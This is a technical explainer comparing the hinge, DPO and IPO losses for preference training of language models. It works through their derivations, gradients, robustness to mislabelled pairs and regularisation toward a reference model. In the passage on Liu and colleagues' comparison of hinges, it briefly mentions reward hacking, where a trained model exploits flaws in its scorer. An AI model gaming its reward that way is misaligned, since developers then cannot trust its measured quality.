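# Hinge, DPO and IPO losses for preference optimisation: gradients, regularisation and hyperparameter sensitivity

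## Preference pairs, the reference model and the three losses

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a human or machine judge has marked as better. The stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model by trial and error to produce answers with a high reward. In 2023 three papers proposed loss functions that fit the language model to the comparisons directly, without a reward model: the hinge loss of SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration), Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO).

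In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert dates the wave of open models trained with DPO to the autumn of 2023, and counts Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models still trained with it. In his view, the choice among such losses matters far less than the base model and the data. In their usual coded form, the three losses all act on the same quantity, but the same numerical setting means something different in each, which causes most of the practical trouble.

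### The data and the reference model

A preference pair is a prompt x together with a preferred answer $y_w$ (w for "winner") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (l for "loser"). The minimal example in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source implementation of all three losses, has the prompt "The sky is", the preferred answer "blue" and the rejected answer "green". Real data are longer and messier. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used 64,000 human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and the summaries came from several models other than the one being trained. According to Lambert, most current DPO data are labelled by a strong language model instead of a person.

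A language model writes token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives every token a probability. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, π(y|x), is the product of these, and its logarithm, the log-probability, is the sum of their logarithms. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a log-probability of about −69. The log-probabilities of two answers to the same prompt therefore commonly differ by several units, which gives a sense of scale when a loss has a target of 5 or 10 units.

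The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts, normally the SFT model. It provides a baseline for measuring how far training has moved the model. Hugging Face's trainer uses the starting model if the user doesn't supply a reference model. Since the copy never changes, its log-probabilities for the pairs are fixed, and a developer can compute them once before training. Lambert says this cuts peak memory by about half.

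### Rewards, drift and the Bradley–Terry model

Why measure the movement at all? A reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and a language model that maximises it without restraint will drift towards odd text that the estimate happens to overrate. RLHF therefore charges for drift. If r(x, y) is the reward of an answer, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big].$$

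The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, so a large β keeps the optimal model close to the reference, while a small β lets it move further away to gain reward.

The reward itself has to come from comparisons, and for that one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

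$$P(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change it. The assumption places all answers on a single scale, so it can't represent judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A preference of exactly 100% would also need an infinite difference, which was later central to the case for IPO.

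### How DPO follows from these two assumptions

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, submitted on 29 May 2023, showed that one can merge the two steps of RLHF into one. The derivation begins with the KL-regularised goal above, which has an exact solution. Dividing by β and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the goal into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

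If the denominator were a probability distribution, this would be a KL divergence, and the minimum would lie where π equals the denominator. It isn't one, because its values do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum Z(x) repairs this and changes the goal only by a constant. The optimal model is therefore

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

the reference model reweighted by reward. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives each 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1 the better answer ends up at 73%. With β = 10 it barely moves, to 52.5%, and with β = 0.1 it takes more than 99.99%.

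For a real language model this formula is of no direct use. Z(x) is a sum over every answer that the model could possibly write, and nobody can compute it. The trick is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Any trained model, set beside its reference model, thus implies a reward: the answers whose probability rose most are the ones with the highest reward. The literature calls this the implicit reward. The unknown Z(x) is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone, and both answers in a pair share the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels:

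$$P(y_w\succ y_l\,|\,x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big).$$

The remaining expression contains only log-probabilities that can be computed for a given pair. Replacing π* with the model being trained and maximising the probability of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss, which is the negative logarithm of this expression averaged over the dataset. Training needs no reward model and no sampling of new answers.

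The equivalence with RLHF concerns the optimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2023) proves that it holds even when real preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry, provided the reward fit has a finite best solution. This does not guarantee that a model halfway through training, or one that stops early, is close to what RLHF would have produced.

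### The log-ratio margin and the three formulas

The bracket in the DPO formula, without β, is the log-ratio margin:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives "blue" a log-probability of −2 and "green" −3, and after some training the model gives them −1.5 and −4.5. The preferred answer, "blue", has gained 0.5 and the rejected one has lost 1.5, so Δ is 2. Grouping the terms by model gives the same result, since "blue" leads "green" by 3 under the trained model and by 1 under the reference model. Δ therefore measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. At the first step of training, the model and its reference are the same, so Δ is 0 for every pair.

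In terms of Δ, the losses for a single pair are

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\big),\qquad L_{\text{hinge}}=\max(0,\,1-\beta\Delta),\qquad L_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The AI hardware company Cerebras publishes a loss class that computes Δ once, then branches to one of these three expressions, each a single line of code. The table gives their values at β = 0.1, the default in Hugging Face's trainer.

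| Δ | DPO | Hinge | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.97 | 1.5 | 100 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0 | 225 |

The columns have different units, so values can be compared only within a column. The DPO loss keeps falling as Δ grows but never reaches zero. The hinge loss reaches zero at Δ = 1/β, here 10, and stays there. The IPO loss has its minimum at Δ = 1/(2β), here 5, and rises again beyond it, so a pair at Δ = 10 has the same loss as a pair before training. A loss's target margin is the value of Δ at which its gradient becomes zero, which is 1/β for hinge and 1/(2β) for IPO. DPO has no target margin as long as the label on a pair is always the same.

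### Three substitutes for counting mistakes

Treating each pair as a classification problem also leads to these formulas, and shows more clearly how they are related. The task is to predict which of the two answers the judge preferred, and the sign of Δ is the prediction. The natural measure of error is then the share of pairs with a negative Δ. Statisticians call this the 0–1 loss because each pair counts as either 1 or 0. Gradient descent can't minimise it, because the loss is a step function of Δ and its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump.

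The standard remedy in machine learning is to replace the step with a convex curve that slopes down towards correct predictions. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that the three preference losses are standard examples of such curves. DPO uses the logistic loss of logistic regression, SLiC uses the hinge loss of the support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes), and IPO uses the squared loss of linear regression. When each curve is rescaled to equal 1 at Δ = 0, all three lie on or above the step, so the average rescaled loss is an upper bound on the share of misranked pairs. If the average DPO loss falls from 0.69, its value at Δ = 0, to 0.30, at most 0.30/0.69 ≈ 43% of the pairs can have a negative Δ.

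Tang and colleagues require only that the curve f be convex and slope downwards at zero. Any such curve gives a preference loss f(βΔ), and they list several that nobody had tried, including the exponential loss from AdaBoost. They also show that the DPO substitution does not depend on the logistic form. For any f, fitting a reward function by minimising f on the pairs and then solving the KL-regularised problem for that reward gives the same model as minimising f(βΔ) directly.

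The three losses can favour margins of the same sign but different sizes. Suppose 80% of judges prefer the first answer in a pair, and the dataset contains many of their verdicts, so the pair appears in both orders. Considered on its own at β = 0.1, the pair has its lowest average loss at Δ = 13.9 under DPO, 10 under hinge and 3 under IPO. All three values are positive, so each loss favours the majority's choice. DPO's value is the log of the 4-to-1 odds divided by β. The hinge value would be the same for a majority of 60% or 99%, and IPO's is proportional to the majority's lead over an even split. These results assume that the model can set each pair's margin freely. In practice, one answer may appear in several pairs, and the same weights serve every prompt.

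Δ measures how much more the model favours the chosen answer than the reference model does, so a pair "misranked" by Δ is not necessarily one where the model favours the rejected answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2β), a model trained to zero IPO loss still favours it. For example, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that favours the rejected answer by 8 units, the IPO loss reaches zero at Δ = 5, where the trained model still favours the rejected answer by 3. Hugging Face's trainer logs the share of pairs with a positive Δ as "rewards/accuracies", which can be 100% even when the model ranks many of the pairs wrongly.

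### From SLiC's hinge to the reference-normalised hinge

The hinge loss is the oldest of the three in this field, and its original form did not contain Δ. An earlier version of SLiC, from 2022, ranked a model's own outputs by their similarity to a reference text. In May 2023 Zhao and colleagues put human preference in the place of similarity, and called the result SLiC-HF:

$$L=\max\big(0,\ \delta-\log\pi(y_w|x)+\log\pi(y_l|x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi(y_{\text{target}}|x).$$

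The ranking term falls to zero once the model gives the preferred answer a log-probability at least δ higher than the rejected answer's. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1. The second term, weighted by λ, is ordinary cross-entropy on either the original SFT example or the best of several samples. It keeps the model near its starting point without a second copy of the weights in memory. Earlier SLiC work had also tried a KL penalty for this purpose, with similar results.

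The ranking term does not include the reference model, so how far training must move the gap between the two answers depends on where the model starts. If the SFT model already favours the preferred answer by 3 units, the term is zero from the start and gives no gradient for that pair. If the SFT model favours the rejected answer by 5, the term reaches zero only after training has moved the gap by 6. A hinge on Δ with the same margin of 1 would reach zero after a shift of exactly 1 in both cases.

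Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made that change in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They first divided the ranking term by δ, which changes the loss only by a constant factor and gives the log-probabilities a coefficient of 1/δ that acts as β does in DPO. Then they divided each probability by the SFT model's probability, which turns the raw gap into Δ. They also dropped the cross-entropy term because it had not significantly improved their results. The result is the reference-normalised hinge, max(0, 1 − βΔ), which Hugging Face's trainer computes under the name "hinge". Liu and colleagues describe it as the support-vector counterpart of DPO's logistic regression.

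Liu and colleagues compared the two hinges on a model of 770 million parameters, with a coefficient of 0.05 (so a margin of 20, far above SLiC-HF's 1). When trained directly on human preference pairs of Reddit summaries, the model with the normalised hinge beat the SFT target texts in 66.6% of comparisons, against 60.5% with the plain hinge, as judged by a large language model. On helpfulness dialogues the figures were 22.9% and 15.7%. Two trained reward models gave the same order on the dialogues but the reverse order on the summaries, where the plain hinge scored about 3 points higher with both. Liu and colleagues interpret the reversal as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scorer. That is plausible, but the advantage of normalisation on the summaries depends on trusting one automatic judge over two others.

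### Where IPO's target comes from

IPO arrived last, on 18 October 2023. Azar and colleagues worried that DPO overfits when the labels on a pair are unanimous, and so they started from a different goal. In place of a reward they maximise the probability that the model's answer beats an answer from a fixed policy μ, the source of the answers in the dataset, again minus β times the KL divergence. The closed-form solution from the DPO derivation still applies, with the win rate p(y ≻ μ) where the reward used to be. For any two answers the optimal model then satisfies

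$$\Delta=\frac{p(y_w\succ\mu)-p(y_l\succ\mu)}{\beta}.$$

If we replace the win probability in IPO's objective with its log-odds and assume the Bradley–Terry model, the optimum is the same as DPO's, so the two methods belong to one family.

A dataset does not contain win rates, only single verdicts. Azar and colleagues prove that regressing Δ on the verdict itself, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, has the same solution on average. Every pair then counts twice, once in its recorded order with the target 1/β and once reversed with the target 0:

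$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\Delta-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+\Delta^2\Big]=\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect training. The rest is the IPO loss as it appears in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), without a constant factor used in the original paper. The target of 1/(2β) is the midpoint between a target shift of 1/β and a target of no shift.

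## How hard each loss pushes on a pair of answers

Gradient descent uses the slope of a loss, not its value. Differentiating the three formulas with respect to Δ gives

$$\frac{dL_{\text{DPO}}}{d\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),\qquad \frac{dL_{\text{hinge}}}{d\Delta}=\begin{cases}-\beta & \Delta<1/\beta\\ 0 & \Delta>1/\beta\end{cases},\qquad \frac{dL_{\text{IPO}}}{d\Delta}=2\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big).$$

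Only the DPO derivative needs working out. The derivative of log(1 + e^(−βΔ)) is −β·e^(−βΔ)/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(βΔ) gives 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)) = σ(−βΔ). Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(−βΔ) is the probability, according to the model's implicit reward, that the rejected answer is preferred. It is one half for every pair at the start of training. The worked gradient in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that it falls continuously as the margin grows. The hinge has no derivative at its corner, Δ = 1/β, where software usually sets the slope to 0.

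A training step raises Δ when the derivative is negative and lowers Δ when it is positive. The size of the derivative is how hard the loss pushes on the pair.

### From the slope to the model's weights

The weights θ of the model affect each loss only through Δ, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\frac{dL}{d\Delta}\,\nabla_\theta\Delta,\qquad \nabla_\theta\Delta=\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_l|x).$$

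The reference model drops out of the second factor because its weights never change. This leaves one number per weight, and together these numbers give the direction that increases Δ fastest, which is the same for all three losses. For a single pair, the losses therefore differ only in how far they move the weights along this line, except that IPO reverses direction once the pair has passed its target. They can still produce different models because a training step averages over many pairs, and each loss combines them in different proportions.

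In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) differentiate with respect to the probabilities of the two answers instead. The derivative of log π is 1/π, so their formulas multiply the push by 1/π(y_w) or 1/π(y_l). The ratio between the gradients for the two answers is therefore the same for any function of Δ. Their hinge is SLiC's original loss, which includes a cross-entropy term. That term still trains the model to imitate the preferred answer after a pair has passed its margin, whereas the reference-normalised hinge gives such a pair no gradient.

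### One pair at five margins

The table gives the derivatives at β = 0.1.

| Δ | DPO | Hinge | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.073 | −0.1 | −30 |
| 0 | −0.050 | −0.1 | −10 |
| 5 | −0.038 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.027 | 0 | +10 |
| 20 | −0.012 | 0 | +30 |

At the start, IPO's push is 200 times DPO's, so the two losses would need very different learning rates under plain gradient descent. Changing β also rescales the push, which affects the speed of training. Most language model training uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. Kruzhilov (2026) shows in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that a constant factor shared by all gradients cancels in this division unless the gradients are tiny. The proportions between pairs do not cancel, so the useful comparisons are within a column. A pair at Δ = −10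 has about 1.5 times the weight of a new pair under DPO, the same weight under hinge and three times the weight under IPO.

The slopes also determine how the margin Δ changes during training. Suppose training repeats a single pair, the direction ∇Δ stays fixed, and each step changes Δ by a tenth of the push. Under hinge, Δ rises by 0.01 per step and stops at 10 after 1,000 steps. Under IPO, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance, so Δ is within 1% of its target of 5 after 21 steps. Under DPO, the push shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so Δ takes about 2,700 steps to reach 10, 8,400 to reach 20 and 22,000 to reach 30.

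Tang and colleagues compare this with the contrast between logistic regression and the support vector machine. When a boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, both methods find a similar boundary, but logistic regression keeps making its predictions larger without limit. In practice, DPO's margins stay finite because developers stop training, often after one to three passes over the data.

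### Easy pairs, hard pairs and mixed batches

Now suppose that a batch consists of five pairs with the five margins in the table. The share of the total push that each pair receives is:

| Δ | DPO | Hinge | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 37% | 33% | 37.5% |
| 0 | 25% | 33% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 19% | 33% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 12.5% (downwards) |
| 20 | 6% | 0% | 37.5% (downwards) |

DPO shifts weight gradually from easy pairs to hard ones. Hinge gives the same weight to every pair below its target margin, whether the pair is just short of the target or badly misranked. In this batch, half of IPO's push lowers the margins of the two pairs that have overshot their target.

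The pairs also affect each other because they share the model's weights. An update for one pair changes the margin of another to the extent that their gradients point in similar directions, and Kruzhilov notes that describing a batch exactly requires the products of gradients across all its pairs. In the extreme case, if all five pairs had the same ∇Δ, their derivatives would add up to −0.2 for DPO and −0.3 for hinge, so both would raise all five margins. For IPO the sum would be exactly 0, although four of the five pairs are off target, because the average margin equals the target of 5. IPO thus brings the average of such a group to the target but can leave individual pairs far from it.

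This overlap explains how a pair can overshoot IPO's target. If one answer is polite and the other abusive, training on hundreds of similar pairs may raise the margin to 20 before this pair first appears. IPO then lowers the margin, even though the label is correct and the preference is obvious. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes the uniform target as both regularising and distorting, because it strengthens the signal on pairs where one answer is only slightly better and weakens it on pairs where the difference is large. This applies to datasets with one verdict per pair, since split verdicts lower the margin at which IPO settles.

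Under hinge, a finished pair can start contributing again. If updates for other pairs pull its margin from 10.5 back to 9.5, the pair returns with its full push of 0.1. The software also counts finished pairs when it averages over the batch, so if 48 of 64 pairs have finished, the average push is 0.025, a quarter of what it was at the start. As training goes on, the gradient comes from fewer pairs, and a batch in which every pair has finished contributes none.

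Whether a pair counts as hard depends only on Δ, not on whether the model ranks the two answers correctly. In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho examines this with a hinge that lacks the usual 1, max(0, −βΔ). Every margin starts at 0, so this loss also starts at zero and there is almost nothing to learn. The 1 in the standard hinge gets training started. The logistic curve in the original DPO has half its maximum slope at Δ = 0, so Cho's suggestion that DPO would also learn very little at first doesn't follow.

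Cho also gives the reference model's gap between the answers a separate coefficient, γ. If γ is much larger than β, only pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly produce a gradient at the start. If γ is 0, only pairs that it ranks wrongly do. The standard losses set γ = β, so the reference model's ranking doesn't affect the initial push.

### Mislabelled pairs and outliers

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong. A mislabelled pair is a correct pair with its answers swapped, so its margin has the opposite sign. *PORT* (2026) therefore writes the expected DPO or IPO loss as a mixture, (1 − ε)L(Δ) + εL(−Δ), where ε is the chance of a wrong label. As the model learns from the correct pairs, the margins of the mislabelled ones fall below zero, where DPO and IPO push hardest.

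If ten pairs are so similar that training moves them together, and one has the wrong label, that pair is at Δ = −10 when the nine correct pairs reach Δ = 10. Under DPO with β = 0.1, it accounts for 23% of the total push, though it is 10% of the data. Its share keeps rising until, at Δ = 22, it pulls as hard as the other nine together and progress stops. As with the 80% majority of judges, the model still learns the right preference under all three losses, and the wrong label only limits how strong that preference becomes.

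Real models have enough capacity to fit a mislabelled pair separately from the others, so they can learn the wrong label. This is a plausible explanation for a result from Liang and colleagues, who trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO on Reddit summaries. With 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random, the models were generally worse after the second and third passes over the data than after the first.

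The losses differ most on extreme outliers. At Δ = −50, DPO's push is 0.099, close to its ceiling of β and about twice its starting value. Hinge's push is still 0.1. IPO's push is 110, eleven times its starting value, and it has no ceiling.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) prove this in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. They calculate how far a small fraction of flipped pairs shifts the best weights for clean data as those pairs contradict the clean model more and more strongly. The shift grows without limit under IPO, while under DPO it stays bounded but never falls to zero. They do not cover hinge. Its constant push suggests the same result as for DPO, but the proof requires a loss with curvature, and hinge is piecewise linear.

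IPO's push on a mislabelled pair has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the influence of such pairs as bounded, but this confuses the push with the target, which is finite. The claim is still partly right, because IPO keeps correct pairs near Δ = 5. The same pair with its labels swapped would be near −5, where the push is 20, only twice its starting value. Much larger pushes require a pair whose margin is far below zero for some other reason, for example because the answers are long and small changes per token add up.

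Liang and colleagues trained both models on three datasets, with different shares of the labels flipped, which tests whether IPO suffers more from wrong labels in practice. The table shows how often, in per cent, GPT-4 judged the models' answers better than a fixed set of comparison answers.

| Model and data | DPO, no flips | DPO, 40% flipped | IPO, no flips | IPO, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
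| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 82.7 | 88.5 | 82.9 |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 69.8 | 65.8 | 68.7 | 61.7 |
| Mistral, Reddit | 63.0 | 49.6 | 62.0 | 45.2 |
| Llama 2, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 54.0 | 59.8 | 50.1 |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 51.1 | 44.7 | 51.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama 2, Reddit | 56.8 | 35.2 | 54.2 | 51.6 |

IPO lost less than DPO in three of the six settings and more in the other three. The largest difference, on Reddit summaries with Llama 2, favoured IPO. One comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 90.6 is the published score of a model that another team trained. These results don't suggest that the unbounded push is a general weakness. They don't refute the theorem either, since random flips rarely produce the extreme outliers it describes.

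### Changing the push on misranked pairs

Any remedy is difficult because a strongly negative margin can mean either that the label is wrong or that the model has not yet learned a correct label. A large gradient is harmful in the first case and useful in the second. The size of the loss does not reliably distinguish the two cases. When Liang and colleagues took the fifth of the pairs with the highest DPO loss, only about 34% had flipped labels.

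*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several remedies for noisy labels. Some repair or filter the data, and others change the slope of the loss. One of the simplest is cDPO, which replaces each hard label with a soft one that allows for an error rate ε. Its derivative is β(σ(βΔ) − (1 − ε)). With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this is zero at Δ = 22, so cDPO gives each pair a target margin, which plain DPO lacks. But it only reduces the push on badly misranked pairs from 0.1 to 0.09.

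A related method, rDPO, pushes harder on every pair, including the mislabelled ones. If its error-rate setting is correct, the extra push on correct pairs cancels the effect of the wrong labels on average. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, rDPO did better than DPO in all six settings with 40% of the labels flipped, and worse in all six with no added flips. cDPO beat DPO in only three of the six settings with 40% flipped.

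ROPO, Liang and colleagues' method, directly reduces the push on misranked pairs. At their main setting, the push peaks close to Δ = 0 and falls to a quarter of its maximum as Δ becomes very negative. The full method also filters the data and generates new answers, but they tested the loss alone with Mistral on UltraFeedback. With 20% of the labels flipped, it scored 87.6% against DPO's 86.2%, and with 40% flipped, it scored 86.3% against 82.7%. Since only the loss changed, this is fairly direct evidence that DPO's weighting of misranked pairs hurts when many labels are wrong.

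Fujisawa and colleagues go further with a loss called Hölder-DPO, which multiplies a flipped pair's influence by a positive power of σ(βΔ). This factor goes to zero as the contradiction grows. They assume that the majority of labels represents the true preference. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic text, but not for questions of opinion, where the discounted pairs may reflect the views of a minority.

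## How each loss limits drift from the reference model

RLHF keeps a model close to its reference by penalising KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. DPO inherits β from the RLHF objective, but even a large β does not keep the model near its reference when all the labels on a pair agree. Azar and colleagues show that the model that minimises the DPO loss then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

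### When all the labels agree

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and every judge prefers $y_1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $y_1$ is preferred 100% of the time only if the difference in reward is infinite. The optimal model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and an infinite difference divided by β is still infinite. So $y_2$ has zero probability whether β is 0.1 or 1,000.

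The penalty weakens gradually as agreement rises. Agreement of 99% corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6, and 99.9% to a difference of 6.9. Raising agreement by those 0.9 percentage points therefore increases the reward difference by 2.3, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

Small samples can also make judges look unanimous when they disagree. If 80% of judges prefer $y_1$ and the dataset records three verdicts, all three agree about half the time. With only one verdict per pair, agreement in the data is always 100%.

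Standard RLHF drifts less from the reference model than DPO does, even though it fits its reward model to the same labels. Azar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's finite rewards. Infinite rewards would fit unanimous labels best, but developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite and allows the KL penalty to limit drift. DPO loses this protection because it removes the reward model. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

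IPO replaces the reward with a win rate, which can't exceed 1. Azar and colleagues work through the two-answer case with a reference model that gives each answer 50%, and opponents drawn from the same distribution. Half the time $y_1$ meets $y_2$ and wins, and half the time it meets itself, which counts as half a win. Its win rate is therefore 3/4, and that of $y_2$ is 1/4. The difference of 1/2, divided by β, is the optimal Δ, which gives

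$$\pi^*(y_1)=\sigma\Big(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\Big).$$

The table compares this probability with the results for the other two losses. The hinge column follows from the hinge loss's target margin of 1/β, where training that starts from the reference model would stop.

| β | DPO | Hinge | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |

Under hinge and IPO, β does control how far the model moves. But at the common setting of 0.1, IPO limits drift only weakly in this example. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.65, close to the 0.69 of a model that always answers $y_1$.

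*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for IPO's optimum in terms of the preferences, the reference model and the distribution that supplied the answers. A more general limit follows from this formula. Two answers' win rates can differ by at most 1, so IPO's optimum can change the odds between them by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, and its KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 1/β. The factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. These limits hold only if the dataset's source could have produced every answer the reference model can.

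### Experiments with three answers and with a thousand

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on bandit problems with no prompt. The model is a list of answers, each with one adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The main experiments used three answers, a, b and c. Each run took 18,000 steps with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.01 and with batches of nine pairs. They repeated every setting with 10 random seeds, and the results were almost the same across seeds.

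One dataset contained each pair of a, b and c once, with a preferred to both others and b preferred to c. DPO drove the probability of a to 1 at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference model when β was large.

IPO cannot meet all three targets, because margins add. If a gains 5 units on b, and b gains 5 on c, then a gains 10 on c. The least-squares compromise is a margin of 1/(3β) between neighbours and 2/(3β) between a and c. At β = 1, this gives a, b and c probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%. At β = 0.1, they are 96.4%, 3.4% and 0.1%, so most of the reference model's variety is lost there too.

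Tang and colleagues repeated this experiment with more losses. At β = 1, the policy trained with the logistic loss again converged to choosing only a, while the hinge and squared losses kept the probability of a closer to its reference value, as expected from their slopes.

In the opposite case, where an answer never wins, Azar and colleagues report that DPO pushes its probability to zero at any β, whereas under IPO the probability falls gradually as β decreases. They consider this the more common danger, because a small dataset drawn from a huge space of answers will contain many that appear once and lose. However, the dataset printed for this experiment compares only a and b, once in each order, so neither loss would change the score of c. The printed list is probably a mistake. The reported behaviour still follows from the argument for an answer that appears in the data and always loses.

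A larger test had 1,000 answers and judges who were indifferent between all of them, so the ideal model was the uniform reference. After training on 1,000 random comparisons, DPO pushed some unlucky answers to a probability of $e^{-57}$, and raising β helped little. IPO also failed at low β but came close to uniform at high β. In a smaller version with 100 answers, both losses approached the uniform distribution as the number of comparisons grew, and IPO needed far fewer. Because the judges had no preferences to learn, these tests favour any loss that moves the model very little.

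In a test with four answers, $y_4$ beat each of the others 75% of the time. Answer $y_1$ beat $y_2$ 99% of the time but lost to $y_3$ and $y_4$ 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 IPO favoured $y_4$ and DPO favoured $y_1$, and they attribute DPO's preference to the skewing effect of the 99% result.

This can't be a property of DPO's optimum if the answers in each pair come from independent draws. Setting the derivative of the average DPO loss with respect to one answer's reward to zero gives

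$$\sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_j \mu_j\,p_{ij},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the chance that the opponent is answer j, and $p_{ij}$ is the chance that i beats it. The right-hand side is the win rate of answer i. The left-hand side rises with $r_i$, so DPO's implicit rewards rank answers by win rate, just as IPO does. Against a uniform opponent, $y_4$ wins 69% of the time and $y_1$ only 50%. The reported difference must have another cause, such as an uneven sample of pairs or unfinished training. At their optima the two losses agree on the order of the answers and differ in how far apart they place them.

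Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that none of these experiments involved a language model. They repeated the three-answer problem with split preferences and β = 0.00001, and IPO gave all the probability to the top answer, as DPO did. IPO's protection therefore depends on choosing a large enough β.

### The best margin when judges disagree

Most pairs lie between indifference and unanimity, like the earlier example with an 80% majority. In general, let a share p of the judges prefer the first answer, with p above one half. If L(Δ) is the loss for a label in favour of the first answer, the average loss is

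$$p\,L(\Delta)+(1-p)\,L(-\Delta).$$

For DPO, the slope is zero when $p\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=(1-p)\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. This means σ(βΔ) = p, so the model's predicted preference matches the actual one, and

$$\Delta_{\text{DPO}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

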